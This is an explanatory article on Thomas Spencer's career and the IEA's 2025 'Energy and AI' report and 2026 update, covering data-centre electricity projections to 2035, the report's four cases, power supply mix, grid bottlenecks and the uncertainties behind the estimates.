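# Thomas Spencer and the IEA's 2025 report "Energy and AI"

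## Thomas Spencer, the IEA and how the report was made

Thomas Spencer is an energy analyst at the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that collects energy data and advises governments. He and his colleague Siddharth Singh led the writing of *Energy and AI*, a special report the IEA published in April 2025. The report estimates how much electricity the world's data centres use, projects their use to 2035, and examines the energy sources that could supply them and the uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy industry. A data centre is a building that houses servers, storage and network equipment, with the cooling and power equipment they need. Companies train and run large AI models there, so data centres currently account for most of AI's electricity use.

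### Career

Spencer worked on climate policy and power grids before he turned to computing. He studied English literature and philosophy at the University of Western Australia, then carbon management at the University of Edinburgh. From 2011 to 2017 he worked at the Institute for Sustainable Development and International Relations (IDDRI), a policy institute in Paris, where he directed the Energy and Climate Change Program from 2013 to 2016. According to IDDRI, he published there on the Paris Agreement's rules for ambition, transparency and finance, and sat on a Franco-Chinese expert group that helped both governments prepare for the 2015 climate conference. He also belonged to the French delegation that organised the conference.

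In 2017 he moved to The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI) in New Delhi, where he worked on India's electricity system. *Renewable Power Pathways* (Spencer, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) modelled how India could integrate wind and solar power by 2030. A later TERI study (2021), with Spencer as lead author, examined the costs that renewables impose on the rest of the grid even where they are the cheapest source of electricity. Data centres raise a similar problem on the demand side, because the grid has to absorb a large new load in a particular place.

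Spencer joined the IEA's Energy Modelling Office in March 2021, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. A more recent conference biography, MWC Barcelona's *Thomas Spencer*, describes him as a senior energy analyst who leads the agency's work on energy and AI.

### How the IEA made the report

The IEA had 32 member countries when the report came out, and its work ranged from oil, gas and coal to electricity markets and efficiency. Six months earlier, on 18 October 2024, the report's two lead authors had published a short commentary on the surge of investment in data centres, *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* (Spencer and Singh, 2024). It listed several unknowns, all of which the report addresses: how quickly people would adopt AI and for what, how efficient chips and software would become, what limits chip production and grid capacity would set, and how AI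 would affect the energy sector itself. How people use AI matters because generating video takes far more energy than generating text.

To gather evidence, the agency held a technical forum for experts on 4 December 2024 and a roundtable for decision makers from government, technology and energy the next day, both at its Paris headquarters. Laura Cozzi, the IEA's director for sustainability, technology and outlooks, designed and directed the report, and Spencer and Singh coordinated it. Davide D'Ambrosio and Vincent Jacamon led the analysis of data-centre demand, Brent Wanner of electricity supply, Hugh Hopewell and Alex Martinos of the uses of AI in the energy sector, and Nicholas Salmon of innovation. The acknowledgements list about two dozen more colleagues for key contributions, on subjects from power grids to jobs.

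Reviewers of the drafts included staff of OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as people from oil companies, utilities and governments. Specialists on the energy use of computing also read drafts, including Jonathan Koomey of Koomey Analytics, Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face. Commenting on a draft does not commit a reviewer to its conclusions. The technology companies have a commercial interest in how governments plan for data centres, but they also hold much of the data that everyone else lacks, so the IEA would have known less without them.

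Spencer led the writing, but the report carries a notice that it reflects the views of the IEA Secretariat, the agency's staff, and not necessarily those of member countries, funders or collaborators. Its best-known result, that data centres will use more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, is therefore the agency's projection, and D'Ambrosio and Jacamon deserve at least as much credit as Spencer for the modelling behind it. Only the signed commentary and his reported remarks are reliable evidence of his own views.

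On 16 April 2026, a year after the first report, the IEA published a second special report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), again under Cozzi's direction. The agency does not usually return to a technology so soon. Singh explained in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that AI was moving very fast and the IEA wanted to understand what the new advances meant for energy. Spencer and colleagues organised the report around eleven questions, such as whether data centres are raising electricity prices and whether new ones are moving away from existing clusters, and barely changed the central projection for 2030. Koomey, Luccioni, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are again listed as reviewers. OpenAI, Meta and Masanet are no longer listed, and the French AI developer Mistral is new.

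### Electricity inside a data centre

Analysts usually sort data centres by who runs them. Enterprise data centres do the computing for the company or public body that runs them. Colocation operators rent space, power and cooling to customers who install their own machines, and the IEA groups these operators with firms that sell computing as a service. Hyperscale data centres are the very large sites of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In its 2024 commentary, the IEA put the power demand of an average data centre at 5 to 10 megawatts and that of a large hyperscale site at 100 megawatts or more.

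Megawatts measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. Energy is power added up over time. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW), or a thousand megawatts, continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Counting every announced gigawatt as 8.76 TWh a year nearly always overestimates consumption, because developers tend to announce the maximum a building could hold, then fill it with equipment over several years. Installed equipment also seldom runs at full power. The IEA puts the world's total installed data centre capacity at around 100 GW, including cooling and other supporting equipment. Running all of that continuously would use 876 TWh a year. Actual consumption in 2024 was about 415 TWh, a little under half.

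Utilisation and idle power determine that fraction, which engineers call the load factor. Utilisation is the share of their capacity at which the servers work, and idle power is the electricity a server draws while doing no useful work. Both vary a good deal with the type of machine and the job, and operators publish little about either.

Data centres also use electricity for cooling and other supporting equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a site with no overhead would score 1.0. The IEA's global average for 2024 is 1.41, which means that for every 100 units of electricity that reach the computing equipment, another 41 go to cooling, power conversion and other overhead. A low PUE shows only that overhead is small relative to computing, so a site full of half-idle servers can still have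 one.

Most AI work runs on accelerated servers, which contain graphics processors or similar chips that perform many calculations in parallel. A server with two such chips has a rated power below 2 kilowatts, while one with eight can exceed 10. In 2024, accelerated servers used 24% of all server electricity and 15% of data centres' total electricity, which implies that servers of all kinds used a little over 60% of the total. Most of the rest goes to cooling and other overhead, and a smaller part to storage and network equipment.

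The IEA and others use accelerated servers as a proxy for AI because they have no better measure. This proxy leaves out AI models that answer users from conventional servers and includes accelerated servers that run scientific simulations unrelated to AI.

### Demand from 2005 to 2024

Between 2005 and 2015, internet traffic, mobile broadband subscriptions and active social media accounts all grew by more than 25% a year, but the IEA estimates that data centres' electricity use rose by only about 3% a year. The number of servers grew by 4% a year. Companies were moving their computing from enterprise data centres to more efficient colocation and hyperscale sites, and several other measures of efficiency also improved quickly.

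After 2015, growth in digital services slowed, but the stock of servers began to expand by 8% a year and some of the efficiency gains tapered off. Data centres' electricity use grew by about 10% a year from 2015 to 2024, and by about 12% a year from 2017, when growth picked up in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Counting back from 415 TWh in 2024 at these rates gives roughly 175 TWh in 2015 and 130 TWh in 2005. Data centres' share of the world's electricity rose from 1% to 1.5% over the two decades.

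AI caused less of the acceleration in data centres' electricity use than the timing of the public debate might suggest. The upturn began in 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT. Data centres added about 250 TWh of annual consumption between 2014 and 2024, and accelerated servers used only some 60 TWh in 2024. Even if there were no accelerated servers in 2014, they would account for about a quarter of the increase, or perhaps two-fifths with a proportional share of cooling and other equipment, so most of the increase came from ordinary computing. Over the same decade, air conditioning and other space cooling added around 700 TWh, nearly three times as much as data centres.

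The consumption is very unevenly spread. The United States, China and Europe together account for about 85% of it.

| Region | Data-centre electricity use in 2024 | Share of the region's own electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 180 TWh | more than 4% |
| China | about 100 TWh | 1.1% |
| Europe | about 70 TWh | slightly under 2% |
| Japan | under 20 TWh | about 2% |
| India | about 9 TWh | about 0.5% |

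Data centres' electricity use is more concentrated than national averages suggest. By the time of the 2024 commentary, they were using more than 20% of the electricity in Ireland and more than 10% in at least five US states.

These figures are all estimates. Very few governments require data centres to report their electricity use, and most operators do not publish it separately. Researchers therefore infer consumption from equipment counts and assumptions about how hard the equipment runs, and they disagree widely even about years long past. The IEA's own baseline has changed. In October 2024 Spencer and Singh gave data centres' share of world electricity use as around 1%, and six months later the report gave it as 1.5%.

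The IEA supports its estimate by citing a comparison of methods by George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă, who found that careful use of several data sources leads to broadly similar totals. Kamiya also contributed to the analysis and drafting of the IEA's report, and Coroamă reviewed it. The demand model follows a method from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and Arman Shehabi of that laboratory was another reviewer. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people work on this subject, but it means the similar totals support the estimate less strongly than they would if they came from people who didn't work closely together.

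### Spencer's own account

Spencer and Singh discussed the first report on the IEA's podcast in May 2025, in the episode *How energy will shape the future of AI (and vice versa)* (2025). They returned after the second report for an episode of the IEA's *Everything Energy* (2026) about the physical bottlenecks that now constrain AI. Spencer presents the main findings in an IEA video, *How much electricity will AI need?* (2025). He spoke more frankly about the weak points of the analysis at a conference in Eindhoven, which IO+ covered in *The energy industry needs to understand more about compute* (2025).

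Spencer told that audience that energy analysts normally multiply an activity by its intensity. For steel, they multiply the tonnes produced by the energy each tonne takes, and both figures are well known. For computing, no one has a usable figure for how much society will want, and the energy each unit will take depends on chips, software and AI models that are all changing at once. The IEA therefore starts from the world's shipments of servers, storage and network equipment, which it can count. Chip manufacturing capacity limits how fast those shipments can grow. Because chip factories cannot expand quickly, this gives a reasonably firm forecast for a few years, but it is little help in predicting what people will want computers to do in ten years' time.

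Spencer also said that the report's High Efficiency Case, in which the same demand for computing takes less electricity, was "essentially impossible to calibrate" because the data on efficiency do not exist. That scenario is best treated as an illustration. He called the Lift-Off Case, the scenario with the fastest growth, "less probable" but useful as an upper bound.

Spencer worries most about the mismatch between data centres and the grids that serve them. Data centres cluster near cities and have grown to gigawatt size, and developers can finish them years before the transmission lines needed to supply them. He is less worried about global demand, and in Eindhoven he rejected the more sensational claims that AI will consume all the world's energy. In agendaNi's *AI and global structural demand*, he argues that cooling, household appliances and industry drive the growth in electricity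 use in India and southeast Asia, and that AI plays "a relatively minor role". He does not take a position there or in Eindhoven on how capable or how dangerous AI will become.

In Eindhoven, Spencer asked the people who build computing systems to talk to the people who model energy. Until they do, he said, the agency's projections are "necessarily short-term". The report's projections nevertheless run to 2035, though the IEA labels the longer-term results as exploratory.

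## How much electricity data centres will use: the projection and its four cases

The IEA projects that the world's data centres will use about 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024, and perhaps 1,200 TWh in 2035. Its analysts reach these figures by estimating how many servers data centres will hold, how much power each will draw, and how much more the buildings will need for cooling and other overhead. They call this projection the Base Case and also present three alternative cases.

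### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

The calculation starts with annual server shipments. The IEA takes the figures from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm whose series runs from 2019 to 2028, and compares them with figures from Omdia, SemiAnalysis and the Borderstep Institute. For years after 2028, it extends the trend. It adds each year's shipments to the stock of servers in use and subtracts the servers that operators retire. In the Base Case, that stock grows by more than 60% by 2030, and about a third of the growth comes from operators keeping their servers longer.

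For each kind of server, the analysts then work out the average draw:

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Maximum power here means the most a server draws in operation, which can differ from its rated power, especially in accelerated servers. Idle power in modern servers is about 35% of rated power, down from about 60% in 2010. A server that draws 350 watts when idle and 1,000 at most averages 480 watts at 20% utilisation and 675 at 50%, so at the higher rate it does two and a half times as much work for 1.4 times the electricity. Small enterprise data centres typically run below 20% utilisation and well-managed hyperscale sites run at up to 50%, which is why moving work to the larger sites saves so much electricity.

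The analysts add the electricity used by storage and network equipment, then multiply the total for each type of data centre in each region by its PUE. In 2024 PUE averaged 1.14 at hyperscale sites and 1.92 at enterprise sites, and it also varies with climate. They then add up the results for all types and regions to get the world total.

### The Base Case

In the Base Case, total installed data centre capacity grows from about 100 GW in 2024 to about 225 GW in 2030. It grows faster than the number of servers because the average server becomes much more powerful. Accelerated servers still make up less than 10% of the stock in 2030, but their combined capacity rises almost fivefold, compared with 1.8 times for conventional servers. Accelerated servers' electricity use grows by 30% a year and accounts for almost half of the total increase in data centre electricity use. Conventional servers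 contribute about a fifth, and cooling, storage and other equipment make up the rest.

Nearly all of this growth comes from more and bigger machines, not from running them harder. The average load in 2024 was about 47% of installed capacity. In 2030, 225 GW of capacity running constantly at full load would use 1,971 TWh, and the projected 945 TWh is 48% of that. The projection is still sensitive to the load factor. Each percentage point adds about 20 TWh in 2030, so an average load of 53% would add roughly 100 TWh with the same number of servers.

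Better cooling offsets part of the increase. The IEA expects average PUE to fall from 1.41 to 1.29, which cuts the overhead per unit of computing electricity by about 30%. Dividing 945 TWh by 1.29 gives about 733 TWh for the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.41, the same equipment would need about 1,033 TWh in total, so the improvement saves some 90 TWh, more than Europe's data centres consumed in 2024.

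Growth slows sharply after 2030. Consumption rises by about 15% a year until 2030 but by less than 5% a year between 2030 and 2035, and net capacity additions fall from about 21 GW a year to about 10 GW. The IDC forecasts stop in 2028, so the whole slowdown comes in years for which the IEA has no industry data. The 2035 figure of 1,200 TWh therefore deserves much less confidence than the 2030 figure.

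### Three alternatives

In the Lift-Off Case, the IEA assumes that people and companies adopt AI faster and that chip makers can expand production without shortages. Developers also have more choice of where to build, because training and some other AI work don't have to be done near users. More of them generate power on site and keep the grid as a backup. The case requires all of these conditions at once, which fits Spencer's view of it as an upper bound.

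In the Headwinds Case, the analysts assume that AI companies struggle to earn money from their products, investors pull back, and local constraints and supply problems delay construction. Electricity consumption levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030, although computing output still grows each year because equipment becomes more efficient.

In the High Efficiency Case, demand for digital services is the same as in the Base Case, but data centres meet it with less electricity. Operators use smaller AI models where those are good enough, write more efficient software and buy more specialised chips. They also move work out of enterprise data centres. These sites used 106 TWh in 2024 and use 213 TWh in 2030 in the Base Case, but only 10 TWh in the High Efficiency Case. Companies would have to close almost all their own data centres within a few years. That is hard to believe as a forecast, and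 it supports Spencer's admission that he and his colleagues could not calibrate this case.

| Case | Use in 2030 | Use in 2035 | Growth per year, 2024–2030 | Installed capacity in 2030 | PUE in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,260 TWh | 1,720 TWh | 20% | 305 GW | 1.22 |
| Base | 945 TWh | 1,200 TWh | 15% | 226 GW | 1.21 |
| High Efficiency | 800 TWh | 970 TWh | 11% | 185 GW | 1.13 |
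| Headwinds | 670 TWh | 700 TWh | 8% | 158 GW | 1.20 |

The IEA attaches no probabilities to the cases, so a planner can't treat 670 to 1,260 TWh as a range with a 90% chance of containing the outcome, or the Base Case as the midpoint of a distribution. The cases also vary factors separately that tend to change together. Holding demand fixed while efficiency improves leaves out the possibility that cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, in their 2026 update, and expect AI's total electricity use to rise in the near term despite rapid gains in efficiency.

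### Where the growth falls

The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centre electricity use to 2030 in the Base Case. Annual use rises by about 240 TWh (130%) in the United States, about 175 TWh (170%) in China, about 45 TWh in Europe and about 15 TWh in Japan. US data centres used about 540 kWh per person in 2024 and are projected to use more than 1,200 kWh per person in 2030, roughly a tenth of what an American household uses in a year. The 2030 projection is about 200 kWh per person in China, 165 in Europe and 15 in India.

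India had only 2 GW of installed capacity in mid-2024, after doubling in four years, and the IEA expects nearly 5 GW by 2030. Part of the reason is that some industries are required to keep data in the country. The IEA also expects consumption in southeast Asia to more than double, helped by a hub that spans Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor. Even so, emerging and developing economies other than China have half of the world's internet users and less than a tenth of its data-centre capacity. Much of the electricity for their users' computing is therefore used abroad.

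Regional projections for small markets can be badly wrong. The 2025 Base Case projected 0.7 GW of installed capacity in the Middle East in 2030. A year later, Spencer and colleagues counted almost 10 GW of proposed projects there. Most were at an early stage, but completing even one of the largest would make the regional projection too low.

Data centres can account for less than 10% of the growth in the world's electricity demand but nearly half of the growth in the United States because world demand is growing by so much more. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that world consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Most of that 5,400 TWh increase will come from industry, electric vehicles, appliances and air conditioning. Data centres will add 465 TWh over the same five years, on the IEA's latest figures,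 which is just under 9% of the increase.

American demand, by contrast, hardly grew for two decades. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts growth of close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. The US consumes a little over 4,000 TWh a year, so demand would rise by some 80 to 90 TWh annually, with data centres adding about 40 TWh of that. An official statement quoted in Digitalisation World's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* puts data centres' share of demand growth at more than half in Japan and as much as one-fifth in Malaysia. The IEA puts it at only about 5% across emerging and developing economies as a group.

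### How sound are the premises?

The starting point of 415 TWh is itself a model estimate, and the IEA bases its figures for server lifetimes, power draw and utilisation largely on estimates for the United States. If Chinese operators run their servers differently, the error affects a quarter of the world total. An error in the baseline would probably carry through to 2030, since the IEA applies the same method to both years, but it would affect the growth rate less.

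Company reports provide some outside evidence on that rate. From these, Spencer and colleagues estimate that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than the year before. They had to infer Amazon's figure from its water use. In the model, electricity use by all data centres grew by 15% that year. These four companies would be expected to grow faster than the total, because the largest companies have been gaining share.

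AI's share of the total is harder to establish. Accelerated servers are an imperfect proxy, and the IEA found that forecasts of AI's electricity use from Deloitte, Gartner, Goldman Sachs and others differ widely. The agency's two reports also use different measures. The 2025 figures cover only accelerated servers, whose electricity use grows 30% a year to about 300 TWh in 2030. The 2026 update gives around 465 TWh in 2030 for AI-focused data centres, meaning sites with large numbers of these servers. Most of the difference comes from what the measures include, such as cooling, rather than from an upward revision.

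Shipment forecasts are fairly firm for a few years ahead, but they are still an industry's view of its own sales. Suppliers can be too optimistic about orders, and a server that sits in storage because its building has no grid connection uses no electricity. For the 2026 update, the analysts took their accelerator forecasts from Omdia instead of IDC and reached almost the same total. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both firms follow the same few manufacturers.

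To judge whether AI demand on this scale is plausible, the IEA used tests on openly available models to estimate what 100 TWh could generate: more than 4,250 trillion words of text, about 55 trillion images, or some 950 million hours of video. The text figure looks absurdly high as a measure of human demand, but the video figure is only about 1% of the 94 billion hours that Netflix viewers streamed in the second half of 2024. Several hundred terawatt-hours of AI demand is therefore conceivable if video and other heavy uses spread, but difficult to reach with short text answers alone. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps and can run without a person waiting, have since strengthened the case for high demand.

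### The projection against events since 2025

Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, to about 485 TWh, while total world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The Base Case projected average growth of 15% a year, so the first year went roughly as projected. This supports the projection less strongly than it appears to, because the 2025 figure is another estimate based on server shipments. None of the four large technology companies' own figures for that year were available when the update came out.

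The update put consumption in 2030 at about 950 TWh, 5 TWh more than before. In the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, a former State Department official who had reviewed the 2025 report took this as a sign that the demand behind the AI boom remained strong. The reasons Spencer and colleagues give suggest a less comfortable explanation, that the projection barely changed because stronger demand and tighter supply roughly cancelled out.

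The case for a higher number rests on investment and planned projects. Large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and planned to spend about 75% more in 2026. In Texas, the queue of large users seeking a grid connection, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. That is as much as the installed data centre capacity the Base Case projects for the whole world in 2030, and nearly three times the highest demand the Texas grid has met. The IEA is right to treat queues as poor forecasts, since developers will build only an uncertain fraction of the projects in them.

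A loss of investor confidence could slow the construction of data centres even if people kept using more AI. The share prices of the big technology companies and chip designers stopped rising in October 2025 as shareholders worried that spending had outpaced income from AI. The IEA estimates that its projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres from 2026 to 2030, more than the companies can pay from their own cash.

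The analysts answered both arguments by keeping the Base Case and changing the cases around it. They moved the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case for the next few years, because shortages make very fast growth less likely, and had the two lower cases drop below the Base Case later than before. They think growth after 2030 could exceed even their highest case. The agency returned to the subject in its *World Energy Outlook 2026* in November, when Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported a possible doubling. Doubling from the 2025 level would bring demand to about 970 TWh, close to the April figure.

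### Is the growth in AI's electricity use too low?

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. In the updated Base Case, their consumption slightly more than triples between 2025 and 2030, reaching 465 TWh. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. Working back from the 2030 figure, these sites used about 150 TWh in 2025, about 50 TWh more than the year before. To reach 465 TWh, they would need to add an average of a little over 60 TWh a year. The IEA is in effect projecting annual increases only slightly larger than in 2025, so the percentage growth falls as total consumption rises.

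Computing power can grow much faster than electricity use, because chips keep getting more efficient. Leading AI chips have delivered roughly 30 to 40% more computing per watt each year, according to Spencer and colleagues, who used data from the research group Epoch AI. If, for illustration, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, their electrical power would grow by 80 to 90% a year (2.5 divided by 1.4 or 1.3).

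Electricity consumption depends on all the chips in use, so it grows more slowly than sales while sales are accelerating. Even so, growth at the assumed pace would soon exceed the IEA's projection. With typical overhead and an average load of 48%, the extra 50 TWh in 2025 correspond to about 9 or 10 GW of new accelerated servers. If additions then grew by 80 to 90% a year, they would reach about 30 GW in 2027, whereas the Base Case projects around 20 GW a year by 2030.

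Memory shortages make such fast growth unlikely for the next year or two, so the IEA's caution is reasonable over that period. Each AI chip needs large amounts of fast memory, and analysts cited in the update calculate that memory factories can make enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The growth assumed here would exceed that limit in 2027.

The Base Case is harder to defend for the end of the decade. Manufacturers are already building new memory factories, which take about two years to complete, yet the Base Case puts additions of accelerated servers in 2030 below the limit that analysts calculate for 2027. Adding an extra 5 GW of these servers a year for four years would raise consumption in 2030 by roughly 100 TWh, taking the total past 1,000 TWh. Slower growth elsewhere could offset some of that. On these figures, conventional data centres added only about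 20 TWh in 2025, while the Base Case requires about 30 TWh a year.

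## Where the power comes from and what could hold it back

AI servers need a grid connection and enough generating capacity, and both can take longer to secure than the servers themselves. The IEA warns that electricity could become the bottleneck for AI, because developers can build a data centre in one to two years, while a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. The lead times below come from the IEA's 2025 report and the 2026 update by Spencer and colleagues.

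| What someone has to build or deliver | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| Solar farm | 1–4 years |
| Efficient gas plant | 2–4 years, if turbines are available |
| Gas turbine ordered now | about 5 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Transmission line, emerging economies | 2–4 years |
| Transmission line, advanced economies | 4–8 years |
| New nuclear plant | 5–15 years |

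The gap delays only data centres that need a new power line or power plant. Some developers can choose a site with spare grid capacity, draw less power at the grid's busiest hours, or generate their own. How far power supply limits AI depends on how many developers can do any of these.

### The projected mix

Power plants generated about 460 TWh for data centres in 2024, somewhat more than data centres consumed, presumably because some electricity is lost on the way. Coal supplied about 30% of it, renewables 27%, gas 26% and nuclear 15%. In the Base Case, the IEA expects generation to reach 1,300 TWh in 2035. Renewables would add more than 450 TWh, and gas and nuclear would each add about 175 TWh.

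The IEA's summary stresses that renewables meet half of the growth in demand, while the Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025) emphasises fossil fuels. Both readings fit the numbers because the mix changes over time. Gas and coal meet more than 40% of the growth to 2030, and renewables and nuclear meet all of it after that. The projected growth is therefore cleaner in the years when the demand forecast is least reliable.

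The sources of data centres' electricity differ greatly by region. In the United States, where gas is cheap, gas already supplies over 40% of their electricity and adds another 130 TWh by 2030, compared with 110 TWh from renewables. Most Chinese data centres are in the east, where coal dominates the grid. Coal supplies about 70% of their electricity, and coal and renewables each add about 90 TWh by 2030. In Europe, renewables and nuclear cover most of the growth and together supply 85% of data centres' electricity by 2030.

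Fossil fuels supply a larger share of the extra electricity when demand grows faster. In the Lift-Off Case, long connection queues hold back new wind and solar farms, so fossil fuels supply nearly half of the extra electricity to 2030. Gas generation grows about 1.5 times as fast as in the Base Case, and coal twice as fast. In the Headwinds Case, fossil fuels supply only about 15% of the increase to 2035, compared with 28% in the Base Case. Technology companies' investments in new kinds of reactor also fail, and nuclear's share falls to about 10%.

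The 2026 update forecasts more power from gas and less from renewables than the 2025 report. The 2025 figures imply that gas would supply about 295 TWh in 2035 (26% of 460 TWh, plus 175 TWh), but Spencer and colleagues now expect around 340 TWh as early as 2030. Renewables would have reached roughly 410 TWh in 2030 at the first report's growth rate of 22% a year, but the update puts them at 360 TWh.

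### Contracted and physical electricity

Meta, Google and Amazon all report that renewables cover 100% of their electricity use, yet coal and gas generate more than half of the electricity that data centres physically consume. The companies reach 100% largely through power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy electricity from a generator at a fixed price. Most PPAs cover a yearly volume, so the wind or solar farm need not be generating when the data centre is running. It can also be in another region.

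A data centre that draws a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. If it bought exactly that much solar power, the panels would meet only about 40% of its demand hour by hour in most of the United States, according to the IEA. The other 5.3 TWh of solar output would exceed the data centre's needs at sunny hours and go to other customers. At night, the data centre would draw the same amount from whatever plants the local grid was running.

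Google and Microsoft aim to match their electricity consumption with low-emissions supply in every hour by 2030. To estimate the cost, the IEA modelled more than 1,000 combinations of wind, solar and batteries across over 100 regions. In the United States, buying enough onshore wind power to equal a year's total demand meets almost 65% of that demand hour by hour, and a mix of wind and solar meets about 70%. Adding batteries to reach 80% costs about $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh), close to the grid price for industry before fixed charges. Near-complete matching costs over 50% more than the grid price, because the buyer pays for generators and batteries that are underused for most of the year. In China the premium is only about 5%.

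These results weaken the argument, reported by The Irish Times, that steady demand needs steady sources such as gas. But a portfolio that covers 80% of demand still leaves the grid to supply the other fifth, often when other buyers' wind and solar farms are also producing little. Someone has to keep other plants ready for those hours, and the $80 may not cover the full cost.

### Will the reactors and turbines arrive in time?

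Small modular reactors (SMRs) are smaller than today's standard nuclear plants and are designed to be built mostly from factory-made parts. Conditional agreements to buy their output for data centres grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in early 2026, according to the IEA. The first reactors should start operating around 2030.

The 2025 projection depends heavily on small modular reactors (SMRs). It includes nearly 20 GW of new nuclear capacity between 2030 and 2035, mostly from SMRs. Running 90% of the time, 20 GW would generate about 158 TWh a year, which is most of the projected growth in nuclear supply. The IEA expects an SMR to take three to five years to build once the technology is commercial. To finish 20 GW by 2035, developers would have to start building much of it by about 2031, when the first SMRs would have been running for about a year at best.

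The signed agreements give little assurance that the SMRs will be built, because they lack firm financing. Spencer and colleagues contrast them with 7.1 GW of contracts for existing nuclear plants, most of which have a final investment decision. One of these contracts supports the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft expects to get about 835 MW from it starting in 2027. The SMR figures for the early 2030s look optimistic, and if the reactors are late, gas will probably fill much of the gap.

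Gas power also faces a tight supply of turbines. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Buyers in the United States ordered about 54 GW, a little over 40% of the world total, which implies about 130 GW worldwide. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year. They are expanding, but cautiously and mostly within existing factories, after years of weak sales.

Data centres did not cause most of this surge. Spencer and colleagues could trace only about 10% of the American orders directly to them. Another 24 GW went to states with large or fast-growing data-centre demand. Even if all of that were for data centres, they would account for less than a quarter of world orders. But they still have to compete with other buyers for turbines.

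The gas projection is more robust than the SMR projection because utilities can run existing gas plants for more hours and upgrade them. Better blades and cooled intake air could add 4 to 15 GW to America's simpler gas plants without new turbines, although the parts for these upgrades have also become scarce.

### Queues, clusters and the 20% estimate

Connecting a new data centre to the grid takes one to three years in much of the United States, up to seven in Northern Virginia and Germany, and up to ten in the Netherlands. Dublin has paused new connections until 2030. Developers who apply in several places for one project lengthen some of these queues. According to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed British data centres could need 50 GW in total, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Few planners would expand the grid to meet all of that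 demand, but they can't easily tell which applicants are serious.

The IEA estimates that around 20% of the data centre capacity planned for construction by 2030 is at risk of delay. Its analysts examined grid congestion, connection times and local policy in the places where projects are planned, then drew up scenarios for how many projects might be late. The estimate therefore rests on judgement about individual places rather than a measured rate of delay. It is also unclear which causes the estimate covers, because the IEA attributes the delays to grid constraints in one chapter and the same 20% to the combined effect of grids, equipment shortages and slow permits in another.

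The Base Case adds about 125 GW of capacity by 2030, and the IEA estimates that slow grids could delay a fifth of it, or 25 GW. At an average load of 48%, that capacity would use about 105 TWh a year. By this rough calculation, if none of it opened by 2030, consumption would reach about 840 TWh instead of 945, still twice the 2024 level.

Developers could avoid many queues by building elsewhere, especially for AI training, but so far they have done so only to a limited extent. Northern Virginia has more than 5 GW of data centres and over 3 GW under development. It was one of the internet's first exchange points, and tax breaks, cheap power and skilled workers kept developers coming. Spencer and colleagues found that over half of planned capacity worldwide is in existing clusters, and that 19 of the 21 very large American AI sites they examined are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000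 residents. But a city of that size is small, so a site can be near one and still be far from the established hubs.

Equipment shortages slow grid construction. Manufacturers' backlog of transformer orders grew by more than 30% in 2024, and some models cost 2.6 times as much as before the pandemic. Cable prices nearly doubled in five years, and a new cable factory takes three to four years to build.

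Gallium, which manufacturers use in efficient power converters, poses a different kind of risk because China refines about 99% of the world's supply. The IEA estimates that data centres' demand for gallium in 2030 could equal 11% of total demand in 2024. That amount is manageable, but a single government can cut off the supply. When China restricted gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, prices outside China had already more than doubled in under eighteen months.

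### Drawing less at the busiest hours

Utilities size power systems for peak demand, which leaves spare capacity for most of the year. Using ten years of weather conditions, the IEA calculated how much data centre capacity could be added without raising the system's peak if data centres drew less power at peak times. If operators reduced their draw in 1% of hours, the existing US system could take up to 70 GW of new data centres, enough for all the hyperscale, colocation and service-provider capacity added there by 2035 in the Base Case.

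A constant 1 GW load uses 8,760 GWh a year. If it disconnected completely during the 1% of hours when the grid is under stress, about 88 hours a year, it would use 88 GWh less. It would rarely have to disconnect completely, because about four-fifths of its usual supply would still be available in half of those hours, and more than half would be available in 80% of them. The average cut over the 88 hours would be about 30%, which comes to 26 GWh, or 0.3% of the year's electricity. The IEA cites a 2025 study by the Nicholas Institute for Energy, Environment & Sustainability that found similar room for such loads in existing systems.

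The objection to moving work to other hours is that AI hardware costs too much to leave idle. Accelerated servers can cost $30,000 per kilowatt, about ten times as much as an aluminium smelter, and operators keep them around 90% busy. The IEA estimates that buying spare servers to allow this shift would cost about $700 for each MWh moved, nearly nine times the US grid price.

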